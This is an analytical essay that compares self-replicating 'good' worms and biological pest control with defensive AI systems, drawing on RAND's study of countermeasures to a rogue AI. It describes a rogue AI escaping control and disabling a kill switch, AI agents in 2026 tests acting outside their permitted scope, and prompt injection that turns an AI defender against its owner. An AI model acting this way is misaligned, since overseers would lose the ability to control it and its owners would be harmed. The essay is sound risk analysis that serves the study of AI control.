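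It also did not stop anyone from releasing a second version of Welchia, which appeared on 12 February 2004 and was written to remove a worm called Mydoom.A. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) pointed out that Mydoom.A's author had programmed it to stop spreading that same day. The article quoted three researchers who proposed calling Welchia a "jealous worm" rather than a good one. Whoever controls the next version of a helpful worm can also give it another purpose. According to eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message*, a later version of Welchia also carried a list of dates from Japan's wartime history.

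### The fight over household devices

In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras, recorders and routers. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic, in attacks about four times as large as any seen before. Mirai also removed rival programs from the devices it captured. At least three other programs, whose creators claimed better motives, were active on the same kinds of device.

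Wifatch came first, in 2014. An anonymous group calling itself the White Team wrote it and later published most of its code. Symantec reported in 2015 that Wifatch had infected tens of thousands of devices, where it removed hostile programs and left a note urging owners to secure their equipment. Symantec watched it for months and saw no malicious use. Wifatch probably did some good, but nobody measured how many attacks it prevented, and the White Team had used other people's property without permission.

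Hajime, discovered in October 2016, competed directly with Mirai. Its unknown author displayed a message on infected devices claiming to be "just a white hat", a hacker with good intentions. The security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices in 2017. Hajime kept Mirai out of a device only until the owner restarted it. Researchers found no attack function in Hajime, but its author could have added one at any time and would then have had a large number of devices ready to attack with. As far as anyone knows, that never happened, so Hajime may have done slightly more good than harm, though this depended on its author's choice.

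BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in April 2017, destroyed vulnerable devices. Its author, using the name Janit0r, argued that a broken camera can't attack anyone and that manufacturers would not otherwise fix their products. He claimed to have destroyed more than ten million devices before he announced his retirement that December, but nobody has verified the figure. He also claimed responsibility for an attack in July that disrupted more than 60,000 modems in India. Mirai usually left a device working, so BrickerBot was worse for the owner. Any benefit went to the websites that those devices might have attacked, and there is no estimate of that benefit.

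### The argument over good worms

Security researchers were arguing about such programs well before Welchia. Fred Cohen, who wrote some of the first academic work on computer viruses, thought they could be useful and offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful one. *Are There Good Viruses?* notes that he had not yet paid. Vesselin Bontchev of the University of Hamburg asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of useful viruses, and sorted their answers into 12 reasons in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994).

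Several of these objections resemble the case against introducing foreign natural enemies. Once released, a virus reaches machines that its author never tested it on, including some that did not exist when it was written. If it has a bug, the author has almost no way to recall every copy. Antivirus software may flag the virus, and a false alarm does as much harm as a real infection because people waste time looking for the problem. Someone else can also put destructive code inside a trusted virus.

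Critics also argued that an ordinary program could do anything a beneficial virus does, without replicating itself. This objection has no good parallel in biology. Entomologists need the beetle to breed because they cannot manufacture beetles or visit every tree, but a software company can copy a program at almost no cost and send it to any machine whose owner wants it.

Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, agreed that patching was "in shambles" and understood the appeal of a worm that would patch machines whose owners do nothing. He still called it a terrible idea, because it changes people's machines without their consent. The Navy's delay shows why consent matters, since the Navy had a reason for waiting that a stranger releasing a worm could not take into account. Asking permission each time can also be dangerous. Bontchev imagined a virus interrupting a hospital computer to ask permission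 while a patient's life depended on the machine.

Bontchev found that existing viruses written to hunt other viruses failed ten of the 12 tests. But he did not reject self-replication altogether. He proposed a program that would:

- install itself only where the owner had sent an invitation, and otherwise do nothing
- prove its identity cryptographically, as would the machine inviting it
- leave other programs unmodified
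- accept signed orders to update or delete itself

Bontchev's best working example was a company network that offers each computer the latest antivirus software when it logs in and refuses access to anyone who declines. The company owns the network, so it is entitled to set that rule. *Are There Good Viruses?* reports a general consensus against good viruses, but Bontchev thought much of the disagreement was about definitions, because Cohen's definition of a virus, unlike most people's, covered this kind of updating. WeLiveSecurity's *The good virus white knight or red queen* (2011) remarks that antivirus updates now work in much the way Bontchev described.

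Confining a program to one network does not by itself prevent damage. Bontchev describes a worm that two researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto wrote to run useful calculations on idle computers there. Copies left running overnight became corrupted and crashed machines throughout the network, and the researchers ended the experiments.

Later proposals were mostly justified by how fast worms spread. The number of computers infected by Blaster at first doubled about every nine minutes. At that rate, one infected computer becomes about 1,000 in an hour and a half and about a million in three hours. If a company's servers could patch 1,000 computers every nine minutes (an invented figure), they would reach only 20,000 in three hours. Shakkottai concluded in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that a fixed number of servers is hopelessly inadequate and that computers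 should pass patches to one another, so that the number of computers distributing patches also multiplies.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the race begins when the worm appears. Shakkottai also noted that worms exploiting unknown flaws had been uncommon, and Blaster's victims had had 26 days to install the patch. Faster delivery would not have helped people who were testing or ignoring the patch. The argument is much stronger for a worm that exploits a previously unknown flaw, although someone would then have to write and test the cure while the worm was spreading.

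Some designs borrow openly from biology. *Encounter-based worms* (2007) models beneficial "predator" worms that remove hostile "prey" worms and patch the machine, which then counts as infected by the predator. In *Phagocytes*, Chen, Lua and colleagues (2011) limited the hunters to a small, elected group of well-protected computers that monitor the others in a single file-sharing network. They report that this can achieve a "total defense", based on their own evaluation rather than a release on the internet. Such a design has less reach than a worm, but the defenders' locations are known.

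### Clean-ups under a court order

Larry Seltzer, a technology columnist, objected to vigilantes of every kind. In *Return of the Anti-Zombies*, he told them to protect themselves, warn others, and leave enforcement to people with the authority to do it. He said those people would show up some day, and they since have.

In April 2011 an American court allowed the authorities to replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a program that stole passwords and banking details. The court also allowed them to send infected computers in the United States a command to stop the program. The FBI later removed Coreflood from about 19,000 computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

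Hackers had left hidden entry points on Microsoft email servers, and some owners had failed to remove them. In April 2021, a Texas court authorised the FBI to delete the entry points from hundreds of identified servers in the United States without asking the owners first. The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards. According to the Justice Department, the FBI did not repair the underlying flaw or look for other hostile programs, so an owner who ignored the notice could be attacked again.

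In January 2025 the department announced another operation, in which it had worked with French authorities to delete a spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. Investigators had first tested the deletion command to check that it did not interfere with anything else on a computer.

The FBI's commands in these operations did not copy themselves. An official working from a list of computers can try a command on a few of them, stop if something breaks, and say afterwards which ones were affected. Welchia's author could do none of this. A court also has to approve the FBI's plan in advance, and the computers' owners know whom to complain to.

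Preparing a warrant takes far longer than the few hours in which Blaster did most of its spreading, and an American court cannot authorise a clean-up of computers worldwide. Court-approved clean-ups therefore suit infections that stay on known machines for months. Judges can also approve a bad plan, and government agencies do not always act for the benefit of the computer's owner. The security company ESET uses the term "righteous malware" for programs that states and police deploy for their own purposes and against the target's interests, and it recommends checking any such plan against the old objections to good viruses.

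## What the record implies for defensive AI systems

Welchia followed fixed instructions, so anyone who took a copy apart could work out what it would do next. An AI system sent to hunt hostile programs would choose its own methods and could change them as it went. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the American research organisation RAND in November 2025, Vermeer (2025) examined how the United States might respond if a hostile AI system spread around the world. One option was to release other AI systems against it, and Vermeer likened one version of this idea to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem.

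### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer defines a rogue AI as one that operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. He considers only the most extreme case, in which the rogue AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and officials have concluded that it threatens a catastrophe. He also considers only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice, which excludes cutting power to particular data centres and anything that needs long negotiations with other countries.

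Two of the measures he examines involve no AI. The government could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse, or it could try to shut down the internet. The remaining option is to release AI tools, by which he means narrow systems with little or no independence.

One such tool is what Vermeer calls digital vermin, programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing capacity the rogue AI needed. The idea comes from Edward Geist, a colleague at RAND, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation and going feral in real computers. Vermeer asks whether people could use such organisms on purpose. They would have to break into computers and modify themselves fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally, they would also contain a kill switch so that people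 could stop them after the crisis.

He treats the kill switch as optional because cleaning up afterwards might matter much less than stopping the rogue AI, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Both reasons are sensible in an emergency of this size, but they mean the designers might knowingly release something they could never remove.

Digital vermin would be more dangerous than the vedalia beetle because they would not depend on their target to survive. The beetle eats the pest, so it became scarce when the pest did. Digital vermin would compete with the rogue AI for computing capacity, which hospitals, banks and households also need. If the rogue AI disappeared, the vermin would have more capacity to take over. Nontarget effects would be unavoidable, since the vermin work by making computers less useful to everyone else.

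Hunter/killer AI is closer to a predator. It would spread through the same computers as the rogue AI, then find and delete it. Vermeer lists three requirements: it must be able to break into systems, be able to defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control or be "effectively aligned with humans". He suspects nobody could meet the last two requirements together. A hunter with limits has fewer options than a rogue AI without them, but removing the limits gives the hunter the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. A second AI system could supervise the hunter, but the supervision might make it too weak to win.

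A controlled hunter might still defeat the rogue AI because it would have more computing power. A government could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use computers it had broken into. Vermeer acknowledges that this advantage would matter only if an AI system's ability depends mainly on computing power. The advantage would also be smaller if the rogue AI already had access to large data centres, which is possible in his scenario because he assumes that it may be deeply integrated into important systems.

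Despite these doubts, Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than nuclear explosions or an internet shutdown. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack. The internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. AI tools rank first largely because the alternatives are so bad, and Vermeer calls the tools highly speculative. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he complains that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they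 solved.

Heimpel and Cock's guide for regulators allows more risk when the possible benefit is large and the release is likely to succeed. A hunter/killer AI meets the first condition in this scenario, but nobody knows whether it meets the second. An emergency is also a bad time to find out, because officials under public pressure may act after little testing, as they did when they released the wolfsnail.

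Planning ahead would help more than improvising a release. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants stressed the need for resilient systems and a response plan made beforehand. Vermeer also concludes that governments should agree on responses before a crisis, and that preventing one is most important.

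Some safeguards might not require a contest between AI systems. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even an AI system far more intelligent than people would face the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A safeguard based on one of those limits would not have to outwit a rogue AI, and nobody would have to release a second AI to oppose it.

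### The shield that might attack what it protects

People were arguing about self-copying defenders long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He warned that some might escape and outcompete living plants and bacteria, a danger that became known as the "gray goo problem". He proposed an "active shield", a population of defensive nanomachines that would seek out and destroy the dangerous ones.

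Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected this remedy in an essay for Wired (2000). He compared the shield to an immune system for all life on Earth and wrote that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems", meaning that it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He thought that shields against dangerous robots or engineered organisms would have similar faults, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. He proposed giving up research on the most dangerous technologies, which he called relinquishment, and cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

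Joy did not explain how a shield would come to attack the wrong things, but a calculation with invented numbers shows one way. Suppose a defensive AI system checks a million programs and deletes every hostile one, but also deletes one in every 1,000 harmless ones by mistake. During an outbreak, 10,000 of the programs are hostile. The system deletes those and about 990 harmless ones, so about 9 percent of its deletions are mistakes. Later, when only ten of the million are hostile, it deletes those and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 99 percent of its deletions are mistakes.

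The system has not changed and is just as accurate after the outbreak, but it now does more harm than good because hostile programs have become rare. A person who reviewed the list before anything was deleted could catch most of the mistakes, but a shield that acts by itself everywhere would have no such check. It would need to become less active as the threat receded, as a specialist natural enemy does when its prey runs out.

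In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy. He accepted that self-copying machines were dangerous but opposed giving up whole fields of research, because he thought this would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. (New Zealand farmers had recently defied a ban on a rabbit virus in this way.) He also noted that many people had once feared computer viruses would destroy networks, but defences had developed in response. He estimated the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people got from computers.

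Kurzweil (2006) later responded to the autoimmune objection. He agreed that a nanotechnology immune system could harm people, but argued that people would not live long without their own immune systems, which can also cause autoimmune diseases.

This comparison leaves out a difference of scale. A faulty immune system makes one person ill, but Drexler's shield would cover the whole planet, so a single fault could affect everything at once. Kurzweil's example of computer viruses also supports a more modest kind of defence than the one he was arguing for. Antivirus programs received updates from a known company and mostly ran on computers whose owners had installed them, rather than spreading by themselves.

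Kurzweil nevertheless believed that defences would eventually have to copy themselves. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had described to him a system that would detect hostile nanomachines, then design and mass-produce an antidote. Kurzweil expected this to work at first, but thought hostile machines would become too intelligent for any defence that could not replicate.

His argument is weaker for software than for nanomachines, because a company can distribute a million copies of a program almost as easily as one. Self-copying adds little unless the program has to reach computers whose owners have not agreed to install it, or computers that an opponent has cut off from the company. The second case could matter a great deal against a rogue AI. In ordinary computer security, though, self-copying mainly lets a defender install the program without asking the owners' permission.

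In the Broadcast Architecture, a compromise designed by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, machines can copy themselves but must fetch the instructions from a secure central server. Switching off the server would stop any further copying. Kurzweil noted that this is impossible in biology, where every cell carries its own instructions. If the wolfsnail had worked this way, officials in Honolulu could have stopped it from breeding. But an attacker who took over the server would control the whole population, and Kurzweil said in 2006 that a determined person could find ways to defeat the design.

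### The argument for AI defenders

People who want AI systems in computer defence point out that attackers already have them. An AI system can search for weaknesses around the clock and try many at once, and a defender who relies on human staff may respond too slowly. Refusing to use AI can therefore do harm, just as refusing to release a wasp against the gall wasp would have harmed Hawaii's wiliwili trees.

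Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that if somebody built a dangerous AI system, well-intentioned people with more money and better organisation could build others to defeat it. This is plausible if the defenders do have more resources and the contest lasts long enough for those resources to matter. It is less convincing if an attacker can do irreparable damage before the defenders react. Vermeer's doubt about hunter/killer AI also applies, because the defenders' system must be both strong enough to win and safe enough to use.

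Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more selective argument in his essay "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). He calls his position "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he wants people to develop technologies that give defenders an advantage over attackers.

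Buterin's test separates two kinds of defensive AI system that LeCun treats alike in his argument. A program that repairs flaws makes a computer harder for anyone to attack. A hunter that can break into computers and take control of them is also a weapon, which anyone who steals or copies it can use. Joy had quoted a similar worry from the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who expected research into a perfect missile defence to produce even worse weapons as a by-product.

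In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used programs. The finalists' systems found 54 of these and repaired 43, and they also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. A contest is easier than ordinary work in some ways, but finding those 18 flaws suggests that the systems are useful outside it too.

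An attacker can use the same ability to find flaws and exploit them. The defender has the advantage of searching a program before releasing it, and a flaw repaired in time is closed to every attacker. But a patch protects only the computers on which people install it, as Blaster's victims found. If AI systems produce many more patches, organisations that test each one before installing it, as the US Navy did, will have more to test and may fall further behind.

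Governments therefore need to do more than buy better tools. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND report on AI and cyberattacks, covers both making critical infrastructure more resilient and bringing AI into cyber defences responsibly. Resilience reduces the damage when a defence fails, including when the defensive AI system itself fails.

### Three kinds of defender compared

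Defensive AI systems can have very little in common. A software company might run a tool that searches its own code for flaws and suggests repairs. A bank might give an AI agent authority to act on its network, such as by disconnecting computers, closing accounts and deleting suspicious programs. A government might release a program that hunts malware by spreading itself from one computer to another. Five properties that mattered for released animals also matter for these systems.

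| Property | Flaw-finding tool | AI agent acting on a network | Self-spreading hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it copy itself? | No | Not normally | Yes |
| How wide is its range of action? | The code it is given | Everything its access allows it to reach | Any computer it can enter |
| Does it subside when the threat does? | It stops when the search ends | Only if its operator reduces its authority | Only if its designers built this in and it works |
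| Can people withdraw it? | Yes, by no longer running it | Usually, but its actions may be hard to reverse | Only if nearly every copy obeys |
| Who watches it? | The staff who review its repairs | The network's staff, often after it has acted | Perhaps nobody on most computers |

The comparison with invasive species is weak for the flaw-finding tool, so the wolfsnail's history gives no particular reason to fear it. The tool cannot establish a population, and a bad repair affects only the program that receives it, though that program may run on millions of computers. The tool's failures are ordinary software failures, and the usual review, testing and gradual distribution should deal with most of them.

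An AI agent with authority over a network is an intermediate case. It does not breed, but it can have the ability to act on much more than its task requires. Its access to computers and accounts is like the full set of species an insect is able to eat, and its instructions are like the smaller set the insect eats in the field. For example, an operator may tell the agent to deal only with suspicious programs but give it a password that also opens the payroll system.

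An operator who relies on instructions to restrain an AI agent takes a similar risk to a regulator who relies on an insect's preferences. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems outside their permitted scope. Technical limits on access are safer than instructions because they still work if the agent misunderstands or ignores its task. They are like releasing the thistle weevil in a country without native thistles, where its wider appetite would do no harm.

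People can usually withdraw a defensive AI agent within minutes by cancelling its access, but this does not reverse what it has already done. Deleted records may survive in a backup, but an hour-long outage of a hospital's computers cannot be undone. On Moorea, too, the wolfsnail's later decline did not bring back *Partula exigua*. An operator therefore has to identify which of an agent's actions are reversible, and can require a person's approval for the rest. Approval takes time, so this works better for deleting a database than for blocking an attack that will succeed in seconds.

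The AI agent is also likely to keep its authority after the emergency that justified it has ended. A bank may give it wide powers during an attack and then leave them in place because nobody wants to be responsible for weakening the defences. Once hostile programs are rare again, a larger share of its interventions will be mistakes, as in the example of the system that checked a million programs. The operator can prevent this by making the extra powers expire unless somebody renews them.

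A defensive AI system that spreads by itself to hunt its targets closely resembles a biological control agent. It establishes itself without further releases, enters places its releasers never examined, and may reach countries that had no say in releasing it, as the cactus moth did. Its safety depends on every copy behaving as intended in conditions its designers could not fully test.

Recalling the hunter is much harder than recalling the AI agent, because a recall that misses a few copies may fail completely. Suppose a million copies exist and 99.9 percent of them carry out an order to delete themselves, leaving 1,000. If those can still spread, and they double every nine minutes, as Blaster's infections did at first, they will number about a million again in an hour and a half. Real growth would slow as the remaining copies ran out of vulnerable computers. The operators could repeat the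 order, but that may not help, because the remaining copies are likely to be the ones that never receive orders or no longer respond to them. Amami's trappers had a similar problem with the last mongooses, although mongooses multiply far more slowly, with only about two young at a time.

In principle, designers could make a hunter behave like a specialist by restricting each copy to one precisely identified program and making it delete itself if it didn't find that program. The hunter would then decline with its target and leave other programs alone, which would make it far safer than digital vermin. It might still fail against the opponent Vermeer has in mind, since a rogue AI could change itself until the hunter no longer recognised it. Letting the hunter update its own description of the target would solve that problem, but its host range could then evolve much faster than an insect's.

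Monitoring is also weakest for the self-spreading hunter. A company can record everything an AI agent does on its own network, which no ecologist could do for a mongoose, but a hunter's operators may have no such records from other people's computers. The owner of a damaged machine may not know the hunter was ever there, and may blame the rogue AI. Harm could then go unrecorded for a long time, as with native moths that nobody counts, and the hunter would look safer than it was.

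### Ways in which software differs from animals

Some differences make a defensive AI system safer than an imported animal. Entomologists could release the vedalia beetle in the Galápagos only once, but engineers can run an AI agent in a copy of a network, see what goes wrong, and start again thousands of times. If an agent made a serious mistake in one run out of 1,000, the probability that 3,000 test runs would show no mistake is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5 percent. A clean record over 3,000 runs is therefore good evidence that the agent makes serious mistakes in fewer than one run in 1,000. Host-range tests seldom provide evidence this strong.

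Even so, a rate of one in 1,000 would be too high for many purposes. At that rate, an AI agent that handled 10,000 alerts a day would make about ten serious mistakes daily. The figures also hold only if the test runs resemble real work. A copied network leaves out most of what real people do, much as an insect tested in a cage does not have to search for its food.

An operator can also switch software off if he controls the hardware it runs on. This is the main safety advantage software has over biological control agents, which are released into forests that nobody controls. A defensive program that spreads itself to other people's machines loses that advantage.

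Speed makes software more dangerous. The wolfsnail took years to cross Moorea, which gave biologists time to rescue some of the tree snails. Welchia overwhelmed the US Navy's network on the day of its release. An AI agent can make thousands of changes before anyone reads the first warning, so a person may notice a problem too late. The operator has to set limits on the agent beforehand, such as how many computers it may disconnect in an hour.

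Copies of a program also tend to share their faults. Insects in a population vary, so a chemical or disease that kills most of them will usually spare a few. If every copy of a defensive AI system has the same blind spot, they may all fail together. Its owners can fix every copy with the same correction, but an attacker who finds the weakness first can use it against all of them.

The largest difference from biological control is that an attacker may try to turn an AI defender against its owner. Cane toads poisoned monitor lizards, but the beetles they were brought in to eat played no part in that. An attacker can hide instructions in a message that an AI agent will read, or forge evidence that an important program is hostile so that the agent deletes it. Joy imagined a shield attacking what it protects through a fault of its own. An adversary could cause the same failure deliberately, and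 the more authority the defender has, the more damage the adversary can do with it.

Attackers also weaken the evidence from testing. A mistake that occurs in one random run out of 100,000 may never appear in a test, but an attacker who discovers what triggers it can cause it every time. Testing teams need to include people whose job is to provoke failures, and they need to repeat the tests as attackers learn. The recorded rates of harm for control agents, mostly around 1 percent or less, can't be used to estimate this risk, because no insect faced an opponent that studied it for weaknesses.

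### How much proof to require

Simberloff and Stiling's rule, that a control agent is guilty until proven innocent, would be a poor blanket rule for defensive AI systems. Applied to flaw-finding tools, it would leave known kinds of flaw open to attackers while the tools' owners tried to prove them harmless, which no software company can do for any product. These tools are easy to supervise and stop, so people can learn about their faults by using them. Delay is likely to do more harm than most of the tools' mistakes.

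The more authority an AI agent has to act on a network, the more evidence its operator needs that it is safe. The operator can first let the agent only recommend actions, and compare its recommendations with the staff's decisions. If the results are good, the operator can let it take reversible actions on a few computers, then gradually extend its access. Entomologists cannot release a beetle in stages like this. Adversaries remain a risk even with this method, because they may wait until the agent has enough authority to be worth attacking.

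The rule fits the self-spreading hunter well, because a release may be permanent and people may not notice the harm. Whoever proposes releasing one should have to show that it will leave other programs alone, that its numbers will fall as its target's do, and that a recall will work even if some copies don't respond. They should also have to show that a program distributed with the owners' consent could not do the job.

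A catastrophe of the kind Vermeer describes could justify a release without that proof, if every alternative were worse. But his scenario leaves little time for testing, so the hunter would have to be built and tested before anyone knew whether it was needed. It would then have to be stored, and somebody could steal it. Testing is also difficult, because a closed network is safe but omits most of the computers the hunter would encounter, and a test on the open internet would amount to a release.
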